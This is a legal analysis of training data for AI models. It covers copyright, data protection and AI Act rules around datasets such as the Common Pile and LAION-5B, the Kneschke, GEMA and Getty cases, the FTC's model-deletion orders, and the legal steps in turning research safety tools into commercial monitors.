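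The most ambitious replacement is the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text presented in *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). To show that such text was good enough, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the Comma models are far behind current commercial models, but the result is strong for models trained without unlicensed copyrighted text.

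The Common Pile suits questions about how training shapes a model because every document is available. Barmina and colleagues compared Comma with a version that other researchers had trained further, largely on Danish text. The extra training only modestly reduced the model's tendency to repeat long passages from the original data. This should discourage developers who hope that later training will make a model forget a private document.

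Open licences do not make text anonymous, so a European team using the Common Pile still has to comply with the GDPR. The collection also differs from commercial training data in ways that matter for memorisation. Comma's training set contains about 464 billion tokens, so the version trained on 2 trillion tokens must have gone through that text more than four times on average, and repetition encourages memorisation. The Common Pile has few recent novels or newspaper articles. A study of Comma can show how a model memorises a software licence, but not whether ChatGPT has memorised a living novelist's work or whether a commercial model learned a dangerous habit from a particular forum. Answering those questions requires the text those models were trained on or information from their developers.

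### Images that no research exemption covers

Exemptions in copyright and data protection law do not affect criminal law. In the United States and Britain, possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime, with no general exception for researchers.

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. A photographer's copyright suit has made it well known to lawyers. 404 Media reported that Stability AI helped fund the dataset and that the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on it. Google decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen after an audit of LAION data found pornography and racist slurs, according to Fortune (2023).

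*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports a Stanford Internet Observatory audit that found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside experts confirmed about a third of them.

The audit was possible because LAION-5B contains links and descriptions but no pictures, so Thiel could analyse it without possessing any images. He used LAION's automatic scores to narrow down the links, then relied on services such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The Canadian Centre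 for Child Protection, which can handle such images, confirmed the matches where possible.

This method protects researchers and victims, but it probably undercounts. A fingerprint can only identify an image that a child protection organisation already has on file, and many of the links had stopped working by 2023.

LAION took its datasets offline when the findings came out. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. LAION had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with records from child protection groups. Removing the links did not delete images people had already downloaded or change models already trained on them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, even for research, had abuse images on their computers unless they had taken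 extraordinary precautions.

Testing the models poses a harder legal problem. To find out whether an image generator will produce abuse images, a tester has to ask it for one, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image. Fingerprints of known images don't help, because the generated image is new.

Britain has now made an exception for testing AI models for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In November 2025 Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the Lords' opposition front bench about amendments to allow this testing in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025). Later that month he presented them to the House of Lords as a defence for authorised people who test and investigate such technology, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

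The Act also makes it an offence to possess a model adapted to make abuse images, so testers need protection for possessing the model as well as for what it produces. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the Secretary of State can permit organisations to possess such models for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do in order to prevent crime.

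Ministers decide who may test. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the press release announcing the plan, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The restriction excludes independent researchers, however well-meaning, but it is easy to justify, because offenders could also use a defence open to anyone who claimed to be doing research. The defence is also aimed at testing technology, so it is less clear that it would cover an audit of a dataset like LAION-5B. A British academic repeating Thiel's study would be wise to work, as he did, from links and fingerprints with a child protection organisation that can lawfully look at the images.

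## Can a company use a dataset that was built for research?

LAION-5B, the dataset in the abuse-image audit, contains links to pictures but no pictures. A company training an image generator on it has to download the pictures itself, which makes new copies. LAION's research exemption does not cover those copies, so the company needs its own legal ground. Critics still accuse companies of using nonprofits like LAION to avoid responsibility for collecting training data.

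### How LAION built the dataset

LAION is a German nonprofit association that promotes research and education. Its founders include Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg. They wanted to give researchers an open version of the huge collections of captioned images that companies like OpenAI kept private.

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes how LAION built its dataset. LAION started from an American dataset that listed the web addresses of images and text describing them. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded the images and used software to check whether each description matched its picture. It discarded the poor matches and recorded the address and description of the rest.

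For this check LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, u and v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A higher score means a better match. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. In March 2022 it published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs for anyone to download for free.

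Companies donated much of the computing. LAION thanked Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI in its announcement. Schuhmann told Bloomberg in 2023 that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had given the group access to cloud processors that would normally have cost about $9,000 or $10,000.

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that researchers at LMU Munich had developed with the company Runway. Stability AI supplied the computing to train it on parts of LAION-5B. Two months after the release, Stability AI raised about $100 million from investors. Google had already trained Imagen on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, along with its own private images.

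### The photographer's case

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found his pictures in the dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION's lawyers replied that it stored only links, and billed him €887 for making an unjustified claim. He then sued for an injunction over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a preview of it from a stock agency's website, whose terms forbade automated access.

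The Hamburg regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph, and it rejected the argument that this was only a fleeting technical copy, because LAION had downloaded the picture deliberately to analyse it. But the court held that section 60d of the German Copyright Act, the national version of Article 3, allowed the copy. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the judges thought that creating a dataset as a basis for training AI could count as research because LAION offered it free to scientists. It made no difference that companies could use the dataset too, or that LAION was not using it for its own research.

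The regional court also commented on section 44b, the German version of Article 4, which lets anyone mine works unless the owner opts out. It thought the agency's ban, although written in ordinary English, was probably a valid opt-out. If so, LAION could copy the photograph in 2021 but a company could not.

#### Why the appeal court called it research

Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (5 U 104/24), holding that both sections protected LAION. Under section 60d, it considered making the dataset to be applied research because the process was methodical, verifiable and aimed at future knowledge. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the judges were impressed by the novel filtering with CLIP and did not regard the work as just a technical service for others.

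Kneschke pointed out that companies profited from the dataset. The court answered that anyone who publishes openly makes the work available to everyone, including companies. Section 60d requires the research organisation itself to pursue non-commercial purposes, and LAION met that condition through its statutes and its free release of the dataset.

Kneschke also argued that companies had decisive influence over LAION, which can disqualify a research organisation from the exemption. The court did not think that donated computing or a payment of $5,000 for access to data gave anyone such influence. Some LAION members worked for Google or Stability AI, but he had not shown that they ran the association on their employers' behalf.

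This is a sensible reading of the statute. If later commercial use cancelled the exemption, a university could lose it whenever a company used its published data. But the control test does not cover a donor that expects to benefit without having control. Stability AI did not need to control LAION or see the dataset first, because LAION planned to release it to everyone.

#### Why the opt-out failed

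Research organisations can ignore opt-outs, so LAION did not need to win this point. A company would need to, because it can rely only on section 44b.

Since at least January 2021, the agency's website had told visitors not to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like to access the website". Under German law, an opt-out for works online must be machine-readable. The appeal court took this to mean that a machine must be able to interpret the text as well as find it, and Kneschke had not shown that software could do so in late 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the clause never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban covered it.

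Kneschke replied that tools like ChatGPT can read such a clause. The judges held that only the technology available at the time of the download counts. He also argued that a programmer could easily have written a suitable tool in 2021, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. The court did agree with him that photographers can rely on an opt-out by an agency that licenses their work.

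The ruling therefore offers little assurance to anyone downloading pictures now. Language models can read terms of service well, and the court left open the possibility that a sentence in ordinary language would count as machine-readable today. Advocate General Szpunar took a similar view in the Gemini case of terms that current crawlers can reliably interpret.

#### What the court left open

The lawyers who summarised the judgment disagree about whether it covers training. Bird & Bird reads it as extending the mining exception to training generative models, partly because the judges mentioned the AI Act's rule on opt-outs. Technology's Legal Edge reads it as covering only the comparison of pictures with captions. The press release supports the narrower reading, because it reports that the appeal court thought it irrelevant whether later training also qualified as mining. Grünecker's *AI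 and Copyright* (2025) likewise warns that the ruling does not settle liability for training a model.

The judges also did not decide whether a miner has to write its own software for reading opt-outs when no standard tool exists, or whether a photographer can rely on the opt-out of a site that published their work without a licence.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained AI on it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called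 the comparison a textbook example of mining, since it produced the information that the picture and caption matched. LAION has the stronger argument, because the German definition of mining expressly includes the analysis of a single work.

Koch also said his court would have to refer any open question about the EU directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the judges refer the case that day, a final ruling is probably more than a year away.

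### "Data laundering"

Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, made the best-known criticism of this arrangement in *AI Data Laundering* in September 2022. Academics and nonprofits collect the data and often train the model, and companies then build products on the result. Baio called this "a kind of data laundering" and wrote that it "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (reprinted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2022). His examples included Stable Diffusion and a Meta video generator trained partly on about ten million clips from WebVid, a dataset that Oxford researchers had collected from the stock agency Shutterstock.

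An earlier case was MegaFace, which the University of Washington built to test face recognition on a large scale. It grew to 4.7 million photos of about 672,000 people, all from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on certain conditions, but nobody had asked the people in the pictures, who included children. Anyone who downloaded MegaFace had to agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. In 2019 the New York Times reported that companies including Amazon, Google, Tencent and SenseTime had used it to train or test face recognition. The university stopped distributing it in 2020, but this did not affect copies already downloaded.

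Baio's charge combines a claim about legal liability with one about accountability.

The claim about liability is mostly wrong when it comes to copying. The permission to copy does not pass to whoever receives the data, and companies that used LAION's list had to fetch the pictures themselves. A company that downloaded MegaFace received the pictures from the university, but it still made a copy when it saved them. Using LAION's list did not protect Stability AI from lawsuits either. In 2023 a group of artists sued the company in California, and Getty Images sued it in London and the United States.

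His argument about accountability was stronger. Kneschke complained to LAION, which had only links, and the companies that had the pictures never had to answer him. A parent who recognised her child in MegaFace could ask the university to delete the photo but would not know which companies had copies.

It is also hard for people to sue those companies for using photos of their faces. In 2019 IBM released a similar research dataset of about a million Flickr photos, which Microsoft and Amazon downloaded. Residents of Illinois, where companies need consent to collect people's facial measurements, sued both. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for the companies because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois.

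### A company in Germany

Suppose a company in Berlin wants to train an image generator using LAION's links. It cannot use section 60d, so it has to meet the conditions of section 44b. It has to check for opt-outs again, because a picture that had no machine-readable opt-out in 2021 may have one now. If 1% of the linked pictures have gained one, the company must skip 58.5 million pictures. According to Bird & Bird, the appeal court expects a miner to prove that no opt-out exists. If one does exist, the owner has to show that it was machine-readable.

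Many of the pictures show identifiable people, so the company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

Even then, section 44b may not cover everything that happens during training. In a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, the Munich court accepted that section 44b covers the copies a developer makes to assemble its training data, but held that it doesn't cover the copies that end up in the model (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The judgment is under appeal (Förster, 2026). If higher courts agree, the Berlin company could download the pictures lawfully and still infringe copyright if its generator memorises some of them.

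The company's safety team would have the same difficulty with photographs as with newspaper articles. If the owners had opted out, a university could copy their pictures to test whether the generator reproduces them, but the company could not.

### A company in the United States

A California company that downloads the same pictures to its own servers has to rely on fair use. LAION's nonprofit status does not help the company, because judges look at what the defendant did with its own copies.

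The company could cite the two San Francisco rulings in which judges called training on books highly transformative. Most of the pictures are on open web pages, so the argument about pirated copies is also weaker against it. An opt-out has no special effect under American copyright law, although a site might claim breach of contract if the company had agreed to its terms.

A company that trains on pictures is more vulnerable to a claim of market harm than one that trains on novels. People who need a picture of a smiling dentist can generate one instead of paying a photographer. Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution, which failed in *Kadrey* for lack of evidence, fits stock photography unusually well. Getty and Shutterstock also sell licences for AI training, so photographers can point to lost fees, as the publishers did in *Texaco*.

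As with books, a safety team that copies pictures only to test the model is much better placed than the developers of the generator.

A company that trains a model in the United States may still be sued in Germany. In 2026 the Munich regional court decided a case between GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, and Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court applied American fair use law to training in the United States and found infringement. The court also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

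This precedent is narrow. The court could hear the American part of the claim because of a German law on collecting societies, so a photographer suing alone might not be able to bring a similar claim there. LAION's links also mostly lead to pictures that anyone can open, so a company following them doesn't need to bypass download restrictions. But if some of the sites now block bots, a company that evades the blocks would be closer to Suno's position.

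### What outsiders gain

Defenders of open datasets reply to Baio that secrecy would be worse. Because Stability AI trained on a public list of image links, outsiders could examine it. Weeks before he published his essay, Baio and the programmer Simon Willison built a browser for 12 million of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. They found that nearly half came from 100 websites, with Pinterest the largest source. Artists have searched the links to see whether their own work is there.

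Safety researchers have also benefited. The audits that found abuse images and racist slurs depended on public links and captions, as did a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues of memorisation in image generators. They found the pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, gave the model their captions, and compared the results with the originals. From 175 million generated images they recovered about a hundred training pictures, some of them photographs of real people. Without the dataset, they would not have known which captions to try or how to confirm a match.

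This is a good argument for letting LAION publish its list, but a much weaker defence of the companies, because an auditor can check a commercial model in this way only if the company discloses what it trained on. Stability AI did so for its first models, but many developers never have. A company can also add private data, as Google did for Imagen, and an audit of the public part doesn't cover the rest. An audit also doesn't help a photographer whose only complaint is that she never agreed to the use of her work.

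### Licences that limit data to research

Dataset makers can try to stop companies from using their data by attaching conditions. LAION instead released its links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. It recommended using them for research and not for finished products, but this recommendation has no legal effect.

Other datasets have stricter terms. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photos behind much of the progress in computer vision, requires researchers to accept terms that allow only non-commercial research and education. If a researcher works for a company, the terms bind the employer too. BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers that a Peking University team labelled for harmfulness, has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The dataset is meant for making chatbots safer, but a company would need separate permission to train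 a filter for its own chatbot on it.

| Dataset | Contents | Commercial use | Do the makers own the contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Links and captions | Allowed, though LAION advises against finished products | No, the pictures belong to others |
| MegaFace | Photos of faces | Forbidden | No, the photos belong to Flickr users |
| ImageNet | Labelled photos | Forbidden | No, only the labels and structure, if anything |
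| BeaverTails | Questions, answers and harm labels | Forbidden | Probably the labels |

People can grant or refuse a copyright licence only for what they own, so ImageNet's makers cannot sue a company for copying a photo that belongs to someone else. They can sue the company for breach of contract only if it accepted the dataset's terms, and a company that found the files on another website may never have done so. The photographers can sue over copies of their own pictures but usually cannot enforce the dataset's terms, because they were not a party to them.

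EU law also gives database makers a right, usually lasting 15 years, if they invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. A German university could use this right against a company that extracted a substantial part of its dataset, even without a contract. But Article 4 limits this right too, so the company may mine the dataset unless the university has opted out. Whether a research-only licence counts as an opt-out would depend on whether it is machine-readable. The United States has no such right, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort alone does not create copyright in a collection of facts. An American university would have little except a contract to protect a bare list of links.

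No dataset maker appears to have sued an AI company for breaking a research-only condition. The makers would have to prove that the company used their data, which is hard when training data are secret, and they would gain little money if they won. Some also depend on companies for computing power or jobs. The conditions therefore mainly restrict careful companies, including safety teams whose lawyers check licences.

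Copyright owners have been more active, though usually against the people who are easiest to find. In 2024, Shutterstock demanded that the Oxford team stop offering WebVid, and the researchers took it down. The removal kept other universities from getting the clips, but Meta had used them to train its video generator two years earlier.

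## What happens when a research model or safety tool becomes a product?

Suppose the university team that studied a language model's features is in Munich. A company might want the model the team retrained to remove an unwanted behaviour, or the team's tool for finding features such as distress in a model's internal activity. The company can use either without receiving the books, web pages and chats the team copied, so it avoids most of the problems of a second-hand dataset. The company still has to work out which rules apply to a commercial service, and whether the model still contains any of the training text.

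### Where the AI Act's research exclusions end

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted by Wolters Kluwer. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model until it is placed on the market or put into service. A chatbot that a company plans to sell does not qualify under Article 2(6), but the company's work on it is exempt under Article 2(8) until release.

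Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service includes the maker's own first use of it for its intended purpose. A company therefore loses the Article 2(8) exemption when it switches on a monitor for its own chatbot, even if it never sells the monitor. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so it probably excludes a trial on 1% of live users but still covers replaying old conversations in a laboratory.

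Publishing weights is harder to classify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that it makes no difference where the provider is established. Much then depends on whether the upload is a commercial activity. It is when a company gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services, but a university that posts a model beside a paper and earns nothing from it has a good argument that its upload is not commercial.

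Researchers can't be sure of that argument. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that lawmakers did not account for the practice of publishing models on GitHub and Hugging Face alongside papers. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exclusions, particularly for product development.

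#### The duties that follow

Most models that safety researchers train are too small for this to matter much. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Comma model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.4 × 10²², just under the threshold. Someone who retrains another developer's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing used for the original, and a safety fix rarely takes nearly that much.

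Above the threshold, a provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. But Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that the exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A university that limits its weights to non-commercial research strengthens its case that it never entered the market, but if a regulator disagrees, the university loses the exemption. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

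A monitor that only reads a chatbot's activity and raises an alarm is not a general-purpose model, and most such systems face few duties under the Act. However, the Act treats software that infers emotions from biometric data as high-risk. Voice counts as biometric data and typed text does not, so a distress monitor could become high-risk when the company adds voice chat. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, after the postponement described in William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

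### Selling a model trained on personal data

The GDPR's research rules let the Munich team reuse chats for its study, but not to train a better commercial version of the monitor. The team has to run the compatibility test before reusing chats for that purpose. Volunteers who donated chats to a university study have not consented to product development.

Selling what the research produced is easier, provided the product contains no personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, December 2024), which the Irish regulator requested, explains how to judge whether a model contains any. The EDPB thinks that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data in a form that someone could recover, even though the model has no list of names to inspect.

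Regulators should accept that a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. They have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Some models fail this test by design, such as a generator trained on one person's recordings to imitate their voice.

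The EDPB adds that the answer may differ between a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download. The same weights could therefore pass the test on a university server and fail it on Hugging Face, where an unknown number of people can try any extraction method.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in July 2024, according to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. The authority concluded that large language models do not store personal data, so people cannot use their GDPR rights against the model itself. The extraction experiments support the EDPB's view. A model that can reproduce most of a novel could also hold a home address that appeared often enough in its training text. Hamburg's view is more plausible for details that appeared once, but the EDPB's test protects every person in the data, not just the typical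 one.

Safety tools vary a lot under this test. A classifier that outputs a single score reveals little to an attacker, although someone might still find out whether a particular chat was in its training set. A language model retrained on harmful conversations, which explains its warnings in sentences, is more likely to repeat what a user wrote. If the team delivers the feature tool with the passages that justify each label, it also gives the company people's chats.

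#### When the training was unlawful

The EDPB also considers models whose developer had no valid legal basis for using the training data. The table applies the EDPB's three scenarios to a distress classifier that a university trained on chats it had no right to use.

| Scenario | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the university runs it as a paid service | Regulators decide case by case. If the university relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts in the balance |
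| The model still contains personal data, and a company buys and runs it | The company must make an appropriate check that the training was lawful, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach |
| The university makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The GDPR still covers new chats that the classifier reads |

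The EDPB links how thorough the buyer's check must be to the risks for the people whose data trained the model. A company that buys a classifier trained on conversations about suicide should expect to look closely. It would want the ethics approval, consent forms and record of sources, which a small laboratory may no longer have three years after the project ended.

The outcome in the last row seems to encourage developers to train a model unlawfully and anonymise it afterwards. The EDPB tries to prevent this by requiring more than a claim of anonymity and by leaving regulators free to punish the original training.

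### Orders to delete a model

A regulator that finds that a model was trained unlawfully can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the data. Where erasing part of a dataset is impossible, the EDPB says the regulator may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. The regulator should consider whether a lesser remedy, such as retraining, would be enough.

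The United States reached a similar remedy through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general privacy statute to enforce, but it can act against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly. Several of its orders have required companies to delete models as well as data.

In the earliest well-known case, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, collected Facebook profile data through a personality quiz, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data to profile American voters. In 2019 the FTC found that the company had deceived users by telling them the app would not collect their names, and ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from the data. The company was already bankrupt by then.

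Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission.

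The most relevant case for safety tools is that of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system often flagged the wrong people, particularly in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. Using the system for security did not exempt Rite Aid from these terms, because it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers.

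These orders bind only the companies concerned, and most came from settlements, so they did not produce detailed court rulings on when deletion is justified. The FTC has little authority over most nonprofits, so it cannot act as easily against an American university as against a company. A company that turns a university's classifier into a product does not get this protection, and is at particular risk if its privacy policy promised not to use users' chats this way. If the university has already published the weights, an order cannot recover the copies people have downloaded.

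### Is the model itself a copy?

The mining exceptions allow copying but not distribution to the public. If a model counts as a copy of the text it memorised, anyone who publishes or sells the model also distributes that text and needs permission. Courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a model counts as a copy a week apart in November 2025, and their answers point in opposite directions.

#### Munich

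GEMA, the German collecting society, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in reply to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found copying in both the model and its answers. Part of the evidence was that the model gave the tokens of the lyrics probabilities "often close to 100%", as Mondaq quotes the judgment. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of measurement on novels.

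OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The judges limited it to the preparation of training data, because a lyric that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. Mondaq describes the ruling as one about memorisation, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reads it as excluding the whole training process from the exception. On that reading, a university that retrains a model on protected novels could infringe even if the model memorises nothing. Szpunar has since taken the opposite view of training in general.

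GEMA won an injunction, damages, and information about the use of the lyrics. The court rejected its claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court conceded that developers cannot easily remove a work from a trained model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement. Filtering a chatbot's answers would help with copies in the output, but the lyrics would remain in the weights, and a company that lets customers download the model can't rely on filters.

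#### London

Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had broken the British law against importing or distributing infringing copies in the course of business. It argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

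In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy because, on the evidence, its weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde 2026). The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but said it still has to be a copy.

#### How far they conflict

The two courts answered different questions on different facts. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could recite particular songs, and the Munich judges asked whether those songs were in the model. Getty's remaining claim did not depend on memorisation, and it argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing any pictures. An English court that saw a model recite nearly all of a novel might well decide that the model contained a copy. Carlini and colleagues recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the London ruling does not prove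 that image generators never store their training data.

Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court was wrong to treat accidental memorisation as infringement, because this stretches the meaning of copying and undermines the mining exception. He has a point, since developers usually try to avoid memorisation and cannot predict exactly which works a model will retain. But the songwriters lose control of their lyrics whether or not OpenAI meant to memorise them.

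The same Munich court went further in its 2026 ruling against Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, it held that a model can contain a copy of a work without storing it exactly, if the model's parameters include some of the work's content and not merely general patterns. Suno argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. The court answered that GEMA only had to show that the model contained these six songs, and that memorisation tends to increase with how often a work appears in the training set.

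None of these rulings is final. Appeals were pending in both Munich cases in July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because its argument had "a real prospect of success" (Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*) and appears not to have ruled by early December.

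If Getty loses, a foreign company could train a safety tool on text that a British company may not copy for commercial purposes, then sell the tool in Britain. If Getty wins, British customers would have to ask how a foreign developer trained its model, even if the model has memorised none of its training data.

The argument about copies matters less for most safety tools than for chatbots. A classifier that outputs only a score is unlikely to contain a recognisable novel. A sparse autoencoder stores directions in another model's internal activity, and those directions can't be read as text. The exception is a model that researchers train to recite protected text, and a team that builds one to test a detector should sell only the detector.

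### Turning a feature study into a production monitor

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in an update on the interpretability team's priorities that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. He added that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work stays within the company, but its purpose changes when a tool that researchers used on selected conversations is applied to customers' chats as they happen.

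The Munich team's tool would need more changes than its buyer might expect, because an autoencoder works only with the model, and usually only the layer, it was trained on. Unless the company's chatbot runs on the same open-weight model, the company is buying the method, the code and the team's experience, and has to record its own model's activity on a large amount of text to train a new autoencoder.

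The company needs new permission to use that text, because Article 3 covered only the university. It can rely on Article 4, buy licences, use openly licensed text or have its model generate text. Its customers' chats would best show what the monitor will encounter, but it has to comply with the GDPR to use them.

| Permission behind the research | Does it cover the commercial monitor? |
|---|---|
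| AI Act research exclusions | No, once the monitor runs on real users |
| Article 3 mining exception | The team's earlier copies stay lawful for research, but the company can't make its own copies under it |
| GDPR presumption that research is compatible | No. Using the old data to improve the product requires the compatibility test |
| GDPR rules on longer storage | No. The company needs ordinary time limits for data it uses for the product |
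| Volunteers' consent to a study | No, unless they also agreed to product development |
| American fair use | Not automatically, because courts judge each use separately |
| Licence of the model that the team studied | Only if it allows commercial use |

The university can still sell its code and expertise, but the team should separate the tool from its research files before the sale. If the university includes a copy of the corpus, the company receives text and chats that it may have no right to keep.

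An American company would have to justify its copying under the four fair use factors again, and the ROSS ruling would make that harder if the company built the monitor from a competitor's labelled data. A monitor that stops a chatbot from reciting novels would have a much stronger fair use case, because it protects the market for the books copied to build it.

#### A classifier that keeps learning

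Classifiers trained on harmful conversations need constant updating because people find new ways to phrase forbidden requests. A university can stop updating its classifier and publish the results, but a company will want to save the chats that its classifier misjudged and train on them the following month, so it keeps collecting personal data long after the research has ended. It has to tell users about this and limit how long it keeps the chats, and it can't rely on the research exception when someone asks it to erase one.

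A classifier's false alarms also affect whether using it is lawful. The election study described earlier implied about five rule-breaking conversations in 250,000. A classifier that caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 2,500 false alarms. If employees read every flagged conversation, they would read about 500 innocent ones for each real violation. Under the EDPB's necessity test, a regulator would ask whether the company could achieve the same result less intrusively, for example by having a second program check the alarms or by showing reviewers only the relevant passage.

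### Can safety supply the legal basis?

Under the GDPR, a company can rely on safety as a legitimate interest, though safety is not a legal basis in itself. The EDPB says that improving threat detection in an information system may qualify. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real, so "preventing AI harm" is too vague, while "detecting attempts to obtain instructions for making explosives" is probably specific enough. When the company weighs this interest against users' rights, its case is stronger if it told them about the monitoring, because their reasonable expectations count.

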